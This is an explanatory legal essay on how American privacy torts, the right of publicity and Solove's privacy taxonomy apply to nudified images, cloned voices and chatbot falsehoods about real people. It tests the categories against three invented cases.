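# Using privacy tort categories to classify harms from generative models of real people

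## The four privacy torts, the right of publicity and Solove's taxonomy

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large collection of pictures, recordings or writing and then produces new material of the same kind. People sometimes use these programs to make pictures, speech or stories about real individuals who never agreed to it. To classify the resulting injuries, American lawyers mostly start from categories older than the technology. These are the four privacy torts (a tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue), the right of publicity, and the sixteen privacy problems that the law professor Daniel Solove sorted into four groups in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006). The right of publicity lets people control uses, mostly commercial, of their name, image, likeness and often voice.

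People complain about altered images, cloned voices and invented text from generative models. Image models can alter a photograph or video of a real person, for instance to make a clothed person appear naked, which is called nudification. Voice models can use a recording of someone's speech to read any script in what sounds like their voice. Chatbots and other text models can make up facts about a named person, such as a conviction or an affair. Goodyear's *Dignity and Deepfakes* uses "deepfake" for realistic synthetic images, video and audio of a person, with examples ranging from a false picture of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci to sexual images of school students and teachers. That definition doesn't cover invented text, which can do similar damage.

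### From the portable camera to four torts

Portable cameras were a worry in 1890 because they let amateurs photograph people without asking, and newspapers were printing gossip as a trade. In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, asked whether American law offered any help to the people photographed or written about.

Defamation law, which covers libel and slander, compensated people for damage to their reputations, so it did not help someone whose feelings were hurt by a true but humiliating report. Contract law helped in some cases. In 1888 an English court stopped a photographer from exhibiting and selling a customer's portrait because doing so broke an implied term of their agreement. But that reasoning depended on the customer having sat for the picture. Once strangers could take photographs secretly, there was no agreement to break, and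 the subject needed a right enforceable against everyone.

Warren and Brandeis thought that judges had already recognised a right to privacy without saying so. Courts had long forbidden people to publish someone else's private letters or diaries, whatever their literary value. In *Prince Albert v. Strange* the court forbade even a printed description of etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure. Property law does not explain that ruling well, because describing an etching is not copying it. Warren and Brandeis explained it as protection of an "inviolate personality" and wanted judges to extend the protection to a person's face, conversation and home life.

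Under the right they proposed, newspapers could still report matters of public interest, and people could not complain about facts they had published themselves or agreed to release. Truth would be no defence, because the wrong lay in depicting private life at all. Publishers would be liable even if they bore the subject no ill will. Victims could recover damages for hurt feelings even if they had lost no money.

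Goodyear sees the same two causes in 1890 and today: a device that copies a person's likeness and a medium that carries the copy to strangers. The comparison works well for distribution but less well for the copy itself, because the photographers of 1890 recorded something that had happened, while a generated picture may show something that never did.

Courts took up the idea slowly, and first in cases about advertising, which Warren and Brandeis had hardly considered. Richards and Solove (2010) write in *Prosser's Privacy Law* that the two lawyers worried about society pages, while the typical early plaintiff was an ordinary person whose photograph had appeared in an advertisement. In the 1902 *Roberson* case, New York's highest court rejected a young woman's claim over the use of her picture in a flour company's advertising. Public annoyance at the decision led the legislature to pass a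 statute the next year that let people sue over unauthorised use of their name, portrait or picture for purposes of trade. Georgia's Supreme Court accepted a nearly identical claim in 1905 without a statute. Suits over the publication of true private facts succeeded later, in Kentucky in 1927 and California in 1931. In 1940 only a minority of states recognised a right to privacy, twelve through their courts and two others by statute.

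William Prosser, the leading American torts scholar of the mid-century, sorted these cases into the categories used today. His 1941 treatise divided them into three kinds. In lectures in 1953 he added false light, which he said had made only a "rather amorphous appearance in half a dozen cases". His 1960 article *Privacy* presented all four: intrusion, disclosure, false light and appropriation. Prosser held that they protected four different interests and had almost nothing in common apart from the name and the general idea of a right "to be let alone". He was also chief reporter, in effect lead drafter, for the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars. A restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, but most courts still treat this one as the main authority on the privacy torts.

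Prosser distrusted the field he was organising. He feared that plaintiffs would bring false light claims instead of defamation claims and so avoid the rules that protect speakers, such as the defence of truth and the requirement in some cases to prove financial loss. Richards and Solove credit him with making privacy law respectable but blame him for limiting it to four narrow categories, with no general principle from which judges could develop new ones. If they are right, some of the gaps in the law on fake images and voices are partly deliberate.

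### What a plaintiff must prove

Each tort has elements, which are facts the plaintiff must prove. If any element is missing, the claim fails, however badly the defendant behaved. The elements below come from sections 652B to 652E of the Restatement, in plainer words.

| Tort | Elements | Example from before generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion (652B) | The defendant intentionally intruded, physically or otherwise, on the plaintiff's solitude or private affairs; a reasonable person would find the intrusion highly offensive | A doctor let a young man with no medical role watch a woman give birth, while she believed that he was a doctor too (*DeMay v. Roberts*, Michigan, 1881) |
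| Appropriation (652C) | The defendant took the plaintiff's name or likeness for the defendant's own use or benefit | An insurance company used a man's photograph in an advertisement (*Pavesich v. New England Life*, Georgia, 1905) |
| Disclosure (652D) | The defendant gave wide publication to a matter of the plaintiff's private life; a reasonable person would find this highly offensive; the public has no legitimate concern with the matter | A creditor put up a sign announcing that a Dr Morgan owed $49.67 (*Brents v. Morgan*, Kentucky, 1927) |
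| False light (652E) | The defendant gave wide publication to something that put the plaintiff in a false light; a reasonable person would find the false impression highly offensive; the defendant knew of the falsity or recklessly disregarded it | A newspaper described the expression of a widow whom its reporter had not seen on his visit (*Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1974) |

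The *DeMay* judges spoke of the woman's right to privacy but formally labelled the wrong deceit; nobody had yet named a tort of intrusion.

Wide publication is often the element that decides a case. The Restatement calls this element "publicity", which is easily confused with the separate right of publicity. The American Law Institute's comments to § 652 (1977) define it as telling the public at large, or telling so many people that the matter is substantially certain to become public knowledge. A broadcast or a story in a magazine with few readers meets this definition, but telling one person or a small group does not, however cruel the purpose.

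Intrusion requires no publication. The wrong is complete once the defendant has looked or listened, and the comments give the examples of training binoculars on an upstairs window, tapping a telephone and opening a letter. But the defendant must have pried into some private space or affair, and a program that invents its content may not have done so.

Appropriation has the fewest elements of the four torts. The plaintiff need not show offence, falsity or wide publication. In the American Law Institute's version, the use need not be commercial either, so someone who takes another person's likeness for a private, non-financial benefit is also liable. Statutes in some states limit the claim to commercial uses, so a claim over a non-commercial use may succeed in one state and fail in another.

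A plaintiff has to decide whether the defendant published true facts, which fall under disclosure, or created a false impression, which falls under false light. Disclosure is less secure constitutionally. A special note in the Restatement acknowledges that it was not firmly established whether the First Amendment allows damages for publishing the truth. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the Supreme Court had ruled out such damages for facts in public records but left the rest of the question open.

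Plaintiffs often plead two other claims alongside the privacy torts. One is defamation, a false statement of fact, told to at least one other person, that damages someone's reputation. Lyrissa Lidsky and Robert Post, the law professors redrafting the Restatement's defamation chapters, explain the elements in The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight*, an interview from March 2026. The statement must be factual and verifiable rather than opinion, materially false, and identifiably about the plaintiff. Since 1964 the Supreme Court has added fault requirements. Public officials and public figures must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and private individuals must show at least negligence when the subject is of public concern.

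A defamation claim can rest on a statement made to one listener, while false light requires wide publication. Unlike defamation, false light doesn't require harm to the plaintiff's reputation. Prosser complained that a person could sue even over "laudatory fiction", such as an invented act of heroism.

The other companion claim is intentional infliction of emotional distress. The plaintiff must show that the defendant engaged in extreme and outrageous conduct, intended to cause severe distress or was reckless about it, and did cause it. Courts have often wanted physical proof of the suffering. In the interview, Lidsky gives the example of a caller who tells someone "you're a criminal and I hate you". The person may be badly upset, but nobody else heard the call, so there is no defamation. The distress claim would probably fail too, because mere insults are usually not outrageous enough. The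 distress claim is closely related to privacy. Prosser, who did much to establish it, wrote in 1939 that privacy was nothing more than a right to be free from deliberately inflicted mental suffering.

Lidsky and Post's redrafting has not yet changed the privacy torts, so the elements in the table stand as they did in 1977. The American Law Institute authorised the project in January 2019, and its members approved the first instalment, *Torts: Defamation and Privacy*, Tentative Draft No. 1, at their annual meeting in May 2026. All fourteen sections of that draft are on defamation.

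The Institute's draft merges libel (written defamation) and slander (spoken defamation) into one tort. Under the older rule, a plaintiff who sued over spoken words had to prove an out-of-pocket loss, unless the words alleged a serious crime, unfitness for one's profession, a "loathsome" disease or sexual misconduct. The drafters dropped that requirement because, in their view, digital media have made the distinction untenable. The ALI Adviser's *Why Unify Libel and Slander* reprints their comment. In a state whose courts follow the draft, a lie in a cloned voice would be treated the same as a lie in print. The drafters also rewrote the rule on when libraries, bookshops and other distributors count as publishers of what they pass on. They left the constitutional fault rules unchanged because those come from the Supreme Court. Lawyers may cite the approved draft as the Institute's position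 until the final text appears.

### The right of publicity

The woman in the flour advertisement did not want her face used. Famous people are more often willing to appear in advertisements if they are paid. A right meant to protect feelings is of little use to them, as a dispute over chewing gum showed.

In *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, heard a dispute between two rival gum makers. Haelan had contracts giving it the exclusive use of certain baseball players' photographs for selling gum. Topps knew of the contracts but used photographs of the same players. Topps argued that a person's only legal interest in his picture was his right of privacy, a personal right not to have his feelings hurt, which nobody can transfer. On this view, the players had merely promised not to sue Haelan, and Haelan had no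 right it could enforce against a competitor.

A majority of the judges disagreed. Jerome Frank wrote for them that a man also has a right in "the publicity value of his photograph", independent of privacy, and can grant it exclusively to someone else. He called this a "right of publicity" and thought it immaterial whether anyone called it property. He reasoned that actors and ballplayers would feel deprived if advertisers stopped paying them, and that an advertiser pays well only for something its rivals cannot use. A company that held such a grant could therefore sue when others used the person's photograph.

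The U.S. Supreme Court has decided only one right-of-publicity case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co* (1977). Hugo Zacchini performed as a human cannonball, and a television station filmed him at an Ohio county fair and broadcast his whole fifteen-second act on its news. The justices held, five to four, that the First Amendment did not shield the station from liability under Ohio law. They compared the right with patent and copyright, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co* recounts, and reasoned that protection gives performers an economic incentive to develop acts worth watching. The decision is a poor guide to cases about mere resemblance, because the station had broadcast for free the act Zacchini sold, and had not faked him or put his face on a product.

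*Zacchini* was still influential. Goodyear argues that courts afterward increasingly treated the right of publicity as a form of intellectual property with economic aims and required a commercial use. Such a right helps an actor whose double appears in an advertisement, but not a teenager whose classmates make a sexual fake of her for amusement. Like several earlier scholars, Goodyear wants courts to restore the concern for dignity that he finds in the right's origins. Meanwhile, legislatures have begun to write separate laws for digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made copies of an identifiable person's voice or appearance.

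The right of publicity never fully separated from appropriation. The Institute's comments describe appropriation as protecting something "in the nature of a property right", which its holder can license exclusively, and lawyers sometimes use the two names for one claim. Where courts distinguish them, appropriation suits a private person with injured feelings, while the right of publicity suits someone whose identity has commercial value.

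### Solove's sixteen problems

Solove objected that Prosser's scheme was more than forty years old and that technology had since produced a range of new harms. He also thought scholars were wrong to look for one feature common to everything that people call private. As he recalls in *Against Privacy Essentialism* (2026), most of them had done so and ended with definitions that were too narrow or too vague. He drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that games have no single feature in common, only a network of overlapping similarities. Solove treated privacy the same way and looked for particular problems that societies had come to recognise, using the law as his main evidence.

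Solove sorted privacy harms into three groups by whether they arise when information is collected, used or released, and put direct invasions of a person's life in a fourth. Most of the short definitions below follow quotations from Solove in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a summary by the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation.

| Group | Problem | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Surveillance | Watching, listening to or recording a person |
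| Collection | Interrogation | Pressing a person to give up information |
| Processing | Aggregation | Combining scattered facts into a fuller portrait |
| Processing | Identification | Linking data to a particular real person |
| Processing | Insecurity | Leaving personal data open to leaks or misuse |
| Processing | Secondary use | Using data for a purpose its subject did not agree to |
| Processing | Exclusion | Giving people no notice of, or say over, the records about them |
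| Dissemination | Breach of confidentiality | Betraying a trust by passing on a confidence |
| Dissemination | Disclosure | Revealing true information that changes how others judge a person |
| Dissemination | Exposure | Revealing a person's body or bodily functions, or states such as grief |
| Dissemination | Increased accessibility | Making available information much easier to find |
| Dissemination | Blackmail | Threatening to reveal personal information |
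| Dissemination | Appropriation | Using a person's identity for someone else's purposes |
| Dissemination | Distortion | Spreading false or misleading information about a person |
| Invasion | Intrusion | Disturbing a person's solitude or daily life |
| Invasion | Decisional interference | Government meddling in a person's private decisions |

Intrusion, disclosure and appropriation appear both among the privacy torts and in Solove's taxonomy, and the shared names cause mistakes. A tort has elements that a plaintiff must prove in court to recover damages. Solove's categories describe kinds of privacy problems and are not themselves legal claims. Someone whose complaint fits his category of "distortion", for example, has to find a claim, probably defamation or false light, and prove its elements.

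If a doctor tells one neighbour about a patient's illness, Solove would call this a breach of confidentiality, and perhaps disclosure as well. A claim under the disclosure tort would fail, because telling one neighbour does not make the illness public. The patient may have a claim under the separate law on duties of confidence, but the taxonomy does not determine whether they do.

Solove's sixteen problems include a group he calls processing, which none of the four torts is aimed at. Disclosure, false light and appropriation concern the release of something to others, and intrusion concerns prying. A person who objects to what a company does with her data before releasing anything will therefore struggle to fit her complaint to a tort, though the taxonomy covers it.

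A problem in the taxonomy is not necessarily a wrong. Solove gives the example of surveillance, which can discourage lawful speech and reading but can also do some good. He wants policymakers to recognize the problem and then weigh it. He also does not consider the list finished. The law professors María Angel and Ryan Calo object that the taxonomy has no clear boundary, and Solove answers this criticism at length in the 2026 article.

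Courts do not always recognize the harms that Solove identifies. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked people in their files as potential terrorists. The Supreme Court held that people whose files the agency had not sent to anyone had suffered no concrete injury and so could not sue in federal court, even though a statute gave them a claim. Solove and his co-author Danielle Citron think the Court overlooked the distress of being on such a list and the loans and jobs people can lose because of such errors.

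## Facts to record before choosing a category

The first step is to record, in neutral words, who did what with whose picture, voice or name, and who saw or heard the result. Starting with a label makes it easy to pick the wrong one, because some of the torts share their names with problems in Solove's taxonomy. "Deepfake" and "defamation" are no better as starting points, because each already assumes something about what happened.

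In *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms*, Veitch, Shem and colleagues (2026) examined 257 privacy incidents from American, British and Australian news reports of 2024. For each incident they recorded whose data it concerned, who acted or failed to act, and what injury followed. They define a privacy violation as an act or omission, outside accepted practice, that causes someone to lose control over information about them. They define harm separately, as an impairment of someone's ability to live as they otherwise would. They left out the spread of misinformation, so a record of generated material also needs to include whether the content is true.

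### Three invented cases

In Case A, a man uses a nudification app to turn a photograph of a clothed colleague into a nude, labels it as fake and shows it to two friends. In Case B, an advertiser clones a narrator's voice for a mattress commercial. In Case C, a chatbot falsely tells one user that a named roofing contractor has been convicted of fraud.

| Fact | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
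| Who can recognise the person | Both friends know her | People who know her audiobooks; the commercial never gives her name | The user, who typed in the contractor's name and town |
| Source material | A photograph on her public social media page | Audiobooks on sale to anyone | No source mentions a conviction |
| What the output asserts | Nothing, if the friends believe the label | That the speaker recommends the mattress, and perhaps that the narrator agreed to take part | That the contractor committed a crime |
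| Label | "AI fake", printed across the picture | None | A standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes |
| Audience | Two people | A national radio audience | One person |
| Gain | Amusement; no money | Sales, and a saved fee | Subscription income, none of it tied to the contractor |
| Consent | None to any alteration | To her publisher, for audiobooks only | None |
| Acts | Making, keeping and showing the picture; supplying the app | Cloning the voice, keeping the clone and broadcasting the commercial; supplying the cloning tool | Producing the answer; supplying the chatbot |
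| What followed | One friend told her, and she now dreads going to work | A regular client hired someone else, thinking she had moved into advertising | The user hired another roofer |

### What each fact decides

Every claim except intrusion depends on whether somebody can recognise the person, even without a name. The Digital Media Law Project's *Who Can Sue For Defamation* gives the example of a report that a local policeman who had recently had a car accident was drinking on duty. The accident is enough to identify him. Under New Mexico's model jury instruction, *Concerning the plaintiff* (NMOneSource), the test is what the recipient of the statement reasonably understood. So in Case A, it doesn't matter that a stranger would not recognise the face in the picture.

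It is harder to show that a statement about a group refers to any one member. A 1952 New York case concerned a book that described most of a department store's salesmen as gay and some of its saleswomen as "call girls". The court let the salesmen sue because there were only 25 of them, but not the saleswomen, because there were 382. Many courts have since treated about 25 people as the limit, though it is not a fixed rule.

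Intrusion depends on how the defendant got the source material. If the man in Case A had taken the photograph from his colleague's locked phone, he might be liable for opening the phone, whatever he did with the picture afterwards. But he copied it from a public page, so it is hard to identify a private place he entered. The source also matters for disclosure, because a chatbot raises a disclosure question if it repeats a real medical record but not if it invents an illness. The nude in Case A likewise shows a body the program made up, not the colleague's own.

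Defamation and false light depend on whether the output gives a false account of the person. A realistic fake can falsely suggest both that the event took place and that the person agreed to the use. Jennifer Rothman notes in *Reframing Deepfakes* (2026) that viewers may still believe the person authorised or sponsored a video even when an absurd scene or a disclosure makes it obvious that the video is fake. In Case B, listeners who recognise the narrator may believe both.

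A label weakens the first falsehood but does not always remove it. According to the Digital Media Law Project, a notice that a story is fiction does not automatically defeat a defamation claim, though a defendant can use it as evidence of what readers would reasonably believe. People can also share content without its label. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, discusses fakes that teachers make to show students how manipulation works. If someone cuts a clip out of the lesson and spreads it without the explanation, Kirkpatrick blames that person for the deception, not the person who made the clip. The record should therefore include whether there was a label and who saw it. The chatbot's standing notice in Case C is weaker than either example, since it does not tell the user which answers are wrong.

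For sexual images, the label may not matter. A review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel's survey of enacted and proposed American bans on sexual deepfakes. These laws typically cover the distribution of photorealistic images of an identifiable person. They don't require an intent to deceive, and a disclaimer is no defence, so the label in Case A would not help the man under such a law. The reviewer concludes that sexual deepfakes cannot be understood purely as a defamation problem.

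False light and disclosure require wide publication, so the single user in Case C is far too small an audience for either claim, though enough for defamation. Both claims would also fail in Case A, even without the label, because the man showed the picture to only two people. A public post may count as wide publication before many people have seen it, so it helps to record where someone posted a fake as well as how many people had seen it by the time of the complaint.

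Appropriation depends on who gained and on whether state law requires the gain to be commercial. California's judge-made version, as Rothman describes it, has no such requirement, so it could cover a man who makes a nude image for his own amusement. California's separate statute and New York's cover only uses connected with advertising, selling or trade, so they fit Case B much better than Case A.

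The gain must also come from this particular person's identity. *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) describes an Illinois suit by American Express cardholders whose names the company had sorted by spending habits for marketing. The court rejected their appropriation claim because the value came from the sorted list, and the company had not deprived any cardholder of value in their own name. The contractor in Case C would face a similar problem, because the chatbot's maker earns money from a service that answers questions about anyone, and the contractor's name adds almost nothing to it.

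### What the person agreed to

Consent needs to be recorded separately for each use, since a person can agree to one use and object to another. Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, divides deepfakes into four kinds, mostly by who approved them.

Unauthorized deepfakes use someone's voice, likeness or performance without permission. One example is "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song that imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd and that many listeners took for a genuine release. Authorized deepfakes have the person's approval, as when the rapper Eminem danced with a younger digital version of himself in a 2024 music video. Fictional deepfakes show people who don't exist, such as the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. They cause no personal injury unless the figure too closely resembles a real person.

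The remaining kind, the deceptively authorized deepfake, is easy to miss. Somebody has legal permission, or appears to, but the person in the fake never knowingly approved that use. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), two voice actors alleged that a company paid them for recordings it said were for "research purposes only", then cloned their voices and offered the clones to its customers. A federal court in New York allowed their claims under the state's privacy and publicity statutes to go forward.

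People can lose control over permission in other ways. Parents may sign for their children, and users accept terms of service that they haven't read. The copyright owner of a recording can often reuse it without asking the performer again. In the 1990s a court let a video game company put martial artists' recorded performances into a new version of a game without new consent. By contrast, a court let the band No Doubt's publicity claim proceed against the maker of a game in which its members had agreed to appear, because the company had gone beyond what the contracts allowed.

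Case B is unauthorized because the advertiser asked nobody for permission. If it had licensed the recordings from the publisher under a broadly worded contract, the case would be deceptively authorized, and the narrator might have a much weaker claim even though the commercial would sound the same. The wording of any contract therefore belongs in the record.

Rothman argues that, for any fake, lawmakers should ask whether the person in it authorized it and whether it deceives the public into thinking it is authentic. She would generally leave alone a fake that is authorized and deceives nobody. Legislatures have mostly written separate rules for elections, pornography and entertainment instead. In her view, this has hidden what the cases have in common and produced overlapping, sometimes conflicting laws. It may also make the laws easier to strike down. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal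 court held a California law on election deepfakes unconstitutional, partly because it covered too little of the problem it was meant to solve.

Her two questions do not separate a labelled nude of a colleague from a labelled parody of a senator. Both are unauthorized and neither deceives anyone, yet few people would treat them alike. Rothman addresses the difference by recognising that pornography is especially degrading, and she would protect some unauthorized fakes for the sake of political commentary and storytelling. Both points depend on the setting. Three of the four privacy torts also require something highly offensive to a reasonable person, which is hard to judge without knowing the setting. It is better to treat the setting as one fact among several than to leave it out.

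### One incident, several acts

The table lists several acts for each case because different people may have done them and different rules may apply. Veitch and colleagues criticise an earlier method of analysing privacy threats because it allows for only one wrongdoer. In many of the incidents they examined, the harm came from the combined actions of more than one party, such as when one party used technology that another had supplied.

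Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which Rothman describes, separates some of these acts. A person may be liable for using someone's voice or likeness in advertising, for making it available to the public while knowing that the use was unauthorized, or for distributing a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness. Case B could involve all three, with a different defendant for each.

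Making or keeping a fake is often harder to challenge legally than sharing one. The typical sexual-deepfake ban in Sobel's survey applies to distribution, so a man who made the nude in Case A and showed it to nobody might not break it. Courts have disagreed about whether merely keeping someone's data is an injury, as Citron and Solove show with two cases under Illinois's law on biometric data (measurements of the face or body). A federal court dismissed a suit over Google's storage of such data without consent because Google had not shared it with anyone. The Illinois Supreme Court held that people suing under the same law need not show actual injury. An advertiser that keeps a cloned voice after its commercial ends can use it again, so the narrator has a reason to object to the advertiser keeping the voice as well as broadcasting it.

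### The wrong and the injury

A wrong is what someone did, and an injury is how it left the other person worse off. Citron and Solove set out seven types of harm, which they treat as a narrower class than the problems in Solove's taxonomy. Several problems can lead to the same harm. For example, someone can lose a job because of either a disclosure or a distortion.

| Type of injury | Meaning | How a fake might cause it |
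|---|---|---|
| Physical | Bodily injury or death | A post in someone's name sends a violent stranger to her home |
| Economic | Loss of money, or of something's value | A company uses a clone instead of hiring the speaker |
| Reputational | Loss of standing in the community | Customers avoid a tradesman because of an invented crime |
| Psychological | Distress, or disturbance of peace of mind | A woman learns that colleagues have seen a fake nude of her |
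| Autonomy | Interference with a person's choices | A speaker can't control what others do with her voice |
| Discrimination | Deeper inequality between groups | Harassers single out women for sexual images |
| Relationship | Damage to trust that people depend on | A worker can no longer trust her team |

Fakery can lead to physical harm, even without AI. Citron and Solove give an example from 2009 in which a man posted an online advertisement with his former girlfriend's photograph and a false claim that she wanted violent sex. More than 160 people replied, and one of them went to her home and raped her.

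The seven types may not be complete. Participants in *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025), a study of people's experiences of privacy incidents, reported injuries missing from the typology, such as a loss of psychological safety.

Courts recognise different injuries for different claims. In privacy tort cases, judges readily accept emotional distress alone, as they did for the indebted Dr Morgan in 1927. In other cases they are much more sceptical of it, and in contract cases they generally want a financial loss. So the colleague in Case A has an injury that the privacy torts recognise, but she has trouble fitting the man's conduct to any of them. The contractor's lost job helps him because it is a financial loss. Citron and Solove contrast such losses with the case of a man whose credit report wrongly recorded a bankruptcy. He could not prove actual damages because he had not yet applied for credit.

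These rules give plaintiffs a reason to describe the wrong injury. People who sued Apple over apps that collected their data won an early ruling by alleging that the transfers drained their batteries and used up storage. Citron and Solove object that the real grievance was the loss of privacy. A record made before anyone chooses a claim should state what the person complains of, even if a court is unlikely to compensate it.

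Some wrongs may involve no injury. Kirkpatrick discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Carl Öhman in which a man makes a pornographic fake from pictures a woman has posted publicly, using technology that guarantees no one else will ever learn of it. Kirkpatrick thinks the man still wrongs her, much as a trespasser wrongs a landowner without damaging anything, because he usurps her authority over how others may use her identity. He admits that some people see only a technological extension of sexual fantasy, and that intuitions on this point have reached a stalemate. Before her friend's disclosure, the colleague in Case A was in nearly the same position as the woman in the thought experiment, except that two people had already seen the picture.

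## Nudified and other fake sexual images

The man in Case A showed two friends a labelled nude made from his colleague's photograph. Few people would doubt that he wronged her, but a claim would fail under three of the four privacy torts and be doubtful under the fourth. The reasons differ for each tort.

### Case A and the four torts

An intrusion claim fails because the man looked only at a picture she had published and a body a program had made up. Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, quotes the legal scholar Emily Laidlaw's version of this objection, that the mischief lies in manipulating the image, not in entering a private space.

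Tsachi Keren-Paz, a professor of private law at Sheffield, finds the question harder than Laidlaw does. He argues that victims and the public rate fake sexual images as about as harmful as genuine ones, and that stripping someone against her will is a kind of sexual abuse, which necessarily involves intrusion. He also considers Jeevan Hariharan's account of physical privacy, which treats watching or listening to someone's body without consent as intrusion. Making a nudified picture requires a real image of the person, so it might count as intrusion under this account. Keren-Paz concedes that the account comes close to a right of publicity, and it would apply equally to a fake of someone fully dressed.

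In February 2024, a fourteen-year-old sued a classmate in New Jersey in what seems to be the first American civil suit over a fake sexual image. She claimed intrusion and disclosure but not false light or defamation. Her lawyers presumably chose the claims they thought worth trying, so the filing doesn't show what a court would accept.

Disclosure fails in Case A because two friends are not the public and because the picture reveals nothing true about the colleague, since the body in it isn't hers. Laidlaw notes that when someone puts a woman's face on an existing pornographic video, the performer whose body appears in it might have a disclosure claim even though the woman does not. The rule has little to do with how either of them feels. The law professor Melville Nimmer observed in 1968 that a young woman humiliated by a nude photograph would be no less humiliated if it turned out that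 someone had put her face on another person's body.

The false light claim fails because of the label and the small audience. The other elements would be easy to prove, because a reasonable person would find the picture highly offensive and a man who ordered it from an app knows that it is false.

Appropriation comes closest, since it requires neither falsity nor an audience. The doubtful element is the benefit to the man, who gained only amusement. Some states require "advantage" instead of commercial use, and Goodyear (2026), in *Kodak to Deepfakes*, thinks this is easy to show because people choose their victims deliberately and usually get some psychological benefit, even when they act from lust, revenge or spite. But almost any deliberate use would qualify on that reading, so a judge who wants the requirement to exclude something may decide that amusing himself and two friends is not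 enough. The colleague would lose anyway under New York's narrower statute.

### Changing the facts

The next table shows how each claim changes if the man posts the picture on a public website, leaves off the label or sells copies. It also covers defamation and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

| Claim | Case A as it happened | Posted publicly with the label | Posted publicly without a label | Labelled copies sold to the public |
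|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Fails: he entered no private place | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Disclosure | Fails: invented body, two viewers | Fails: invented body | Fails: invented body | Fails: invented body |
| False light | Fails: no false impression, two viewers | Fails unless viewers miss the label | Strong | Fails unless viewers miss the label |
| Appropriation | Possible where amusement is a benefit | Possible where amusement is a benefit | Possible where amusement is a benefit | Strong, probably even where the law requires a commercial use |
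| Defamation | Fails if both friends believe the label | Fails unless viewers miss the label | Strong | Fails unless viewers miss the label |
| Emotional distress | Doubtful | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |

Intrusion and disclosure still do not apply, however widely he shares the fake picture, because both depend on where the material came from. If he had opened her locked phone and found a real nude there, she could sue for intrusion immediately, and for disclosure as soon as he posted it.

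If he removes the label saying the picture is fake, she can again claim defamation, even if he shows it to only two people. A false light claim would also require a large audience. If he sells labelled copies, her main claim is appropriation. She could then recover for the commercial use of her face, although her real complaint is that he made a nude of her.

### Defamation

Defamation fits only unlabelled fakes well. Kathleen Ross's *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts* (Michigan Law Review, 2026) makes the fullest case for using defamation claims. Ross imagines a young man who turns a classmate's social media photographs into a convincing pornographic video and shares it.

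The video has no words, but American courts treat doctored pictures as statements of fact. In 2004 Iowa's Supreme Court upheld a finding of libel over a photograph altered to show the plaintiff exposing her breasts. Ross's imaginary video contains at least two false claims: that the classmate took part in the acts it shows, and that she took part in producing pornography. Anyone who knows her will recognise her face. The maker knows the video is false because he made it, so his conduct would satisfy even the strict fault standard that applies when public figures sue for defamation.

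The classmate may also have to prove a financial loss, depending on the state. Ross expects most courts to excuse her, because a video is lasting and easily spread, like a printed libel, and many states still presume damage from a false report of sexual misconduct. If a court does require proof of a loss, a withdrawn job offer is enough. Under the Restatement, the loss counts whether the employer believed the video or merely did not want an employee with that reputation.

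A label disclosing that an image is fake usually defeats a defamation claim. In 1983, a Florida court rejected a man's suit over a magazine photograph doctored to show him making an obscene gesture, because the caption revealed the trick. On that reasoning, the colleague in Case A has no defamation claim if the friends believed the words printed across the picture. George (2024), in *Defamation in the Time of Deepfakes*, sets out a framework for applying defamation law to sexual fakes. Keren-Paz reports that George would allow a claim even when viewers know the image is synthetic, as long as it looks realistic. George relies on *Burton v. Crowell* (1936), in which a federal appeals court let a man sue over an advertising photograph in which an optical illusion made him look grotesquely indecent. The judges thought ridicule could be enough, even though no reader would take the picture literally.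 Few courts have followed that idea far, and it is hard to reconcile with the modern requirement of a false statement of fact.

A label can also get lost when a fake is shared. Ross gives the example of a man who sends friends a fake with a disclaimer, and one of them uploads it without the disclaimer. That friend is liable as a publisher and has turned an admitted invention into a false statement of fact. The man who made the fake may also be liable if he could reasonably have expected someone to pass it on. The words in Case A run across the picture, which makes them harder to lose than a disclaimer in a text message.

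#### Should a court treat nudity as shameful?

To win a defamation claim, a plaintiff must show that the false statement would lower her in the eyes of a substantial and respectable part of her community. Some judges and scholars think courts should also ask whether the community would be right to think less of her. Nobody should think less of a woman for posing nude. One objection to awarding her damages for lost reputation is that the court would lend its authority to the view that she ought to be ashamed.

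Courts have accepted this kind of argument in other settings. In 1978 a Delaware court rejected the claim of a prisoner whom a television station had identified as an FBI informant. He said the report had put his life in danger, but the court answered that "right thinking persons" do not think less of informants. In 2017 a Los Angeles court ruled that a tabloid's false story that the fitness instructor Richard Simmons had changed sex was not defamatory in itself. The judge accepted that many people were prejudiced against transgender people but would not give that prejudice legal effect.

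Ross answers that judges can recognise a prejudice without approving of it, as several have said explicitly when ruling for plaintiffs. She also doubts that judges are especially good at deciding which moral views are justified in a divided society. Her main complaint is that accepting the objection would reward the worst defendants. She imagines a victim from a conservative religious community who loses a job offer over a fake. The man who made it to shame her could then argue that no decent person would think less of her, and avoid liability because the prejudice he exploited was irrational. Ross sees some sense in a compromise in which courts would require proof of actual loss instead of presuming it, but she notes that courts taking the stricter view have gone further than that.

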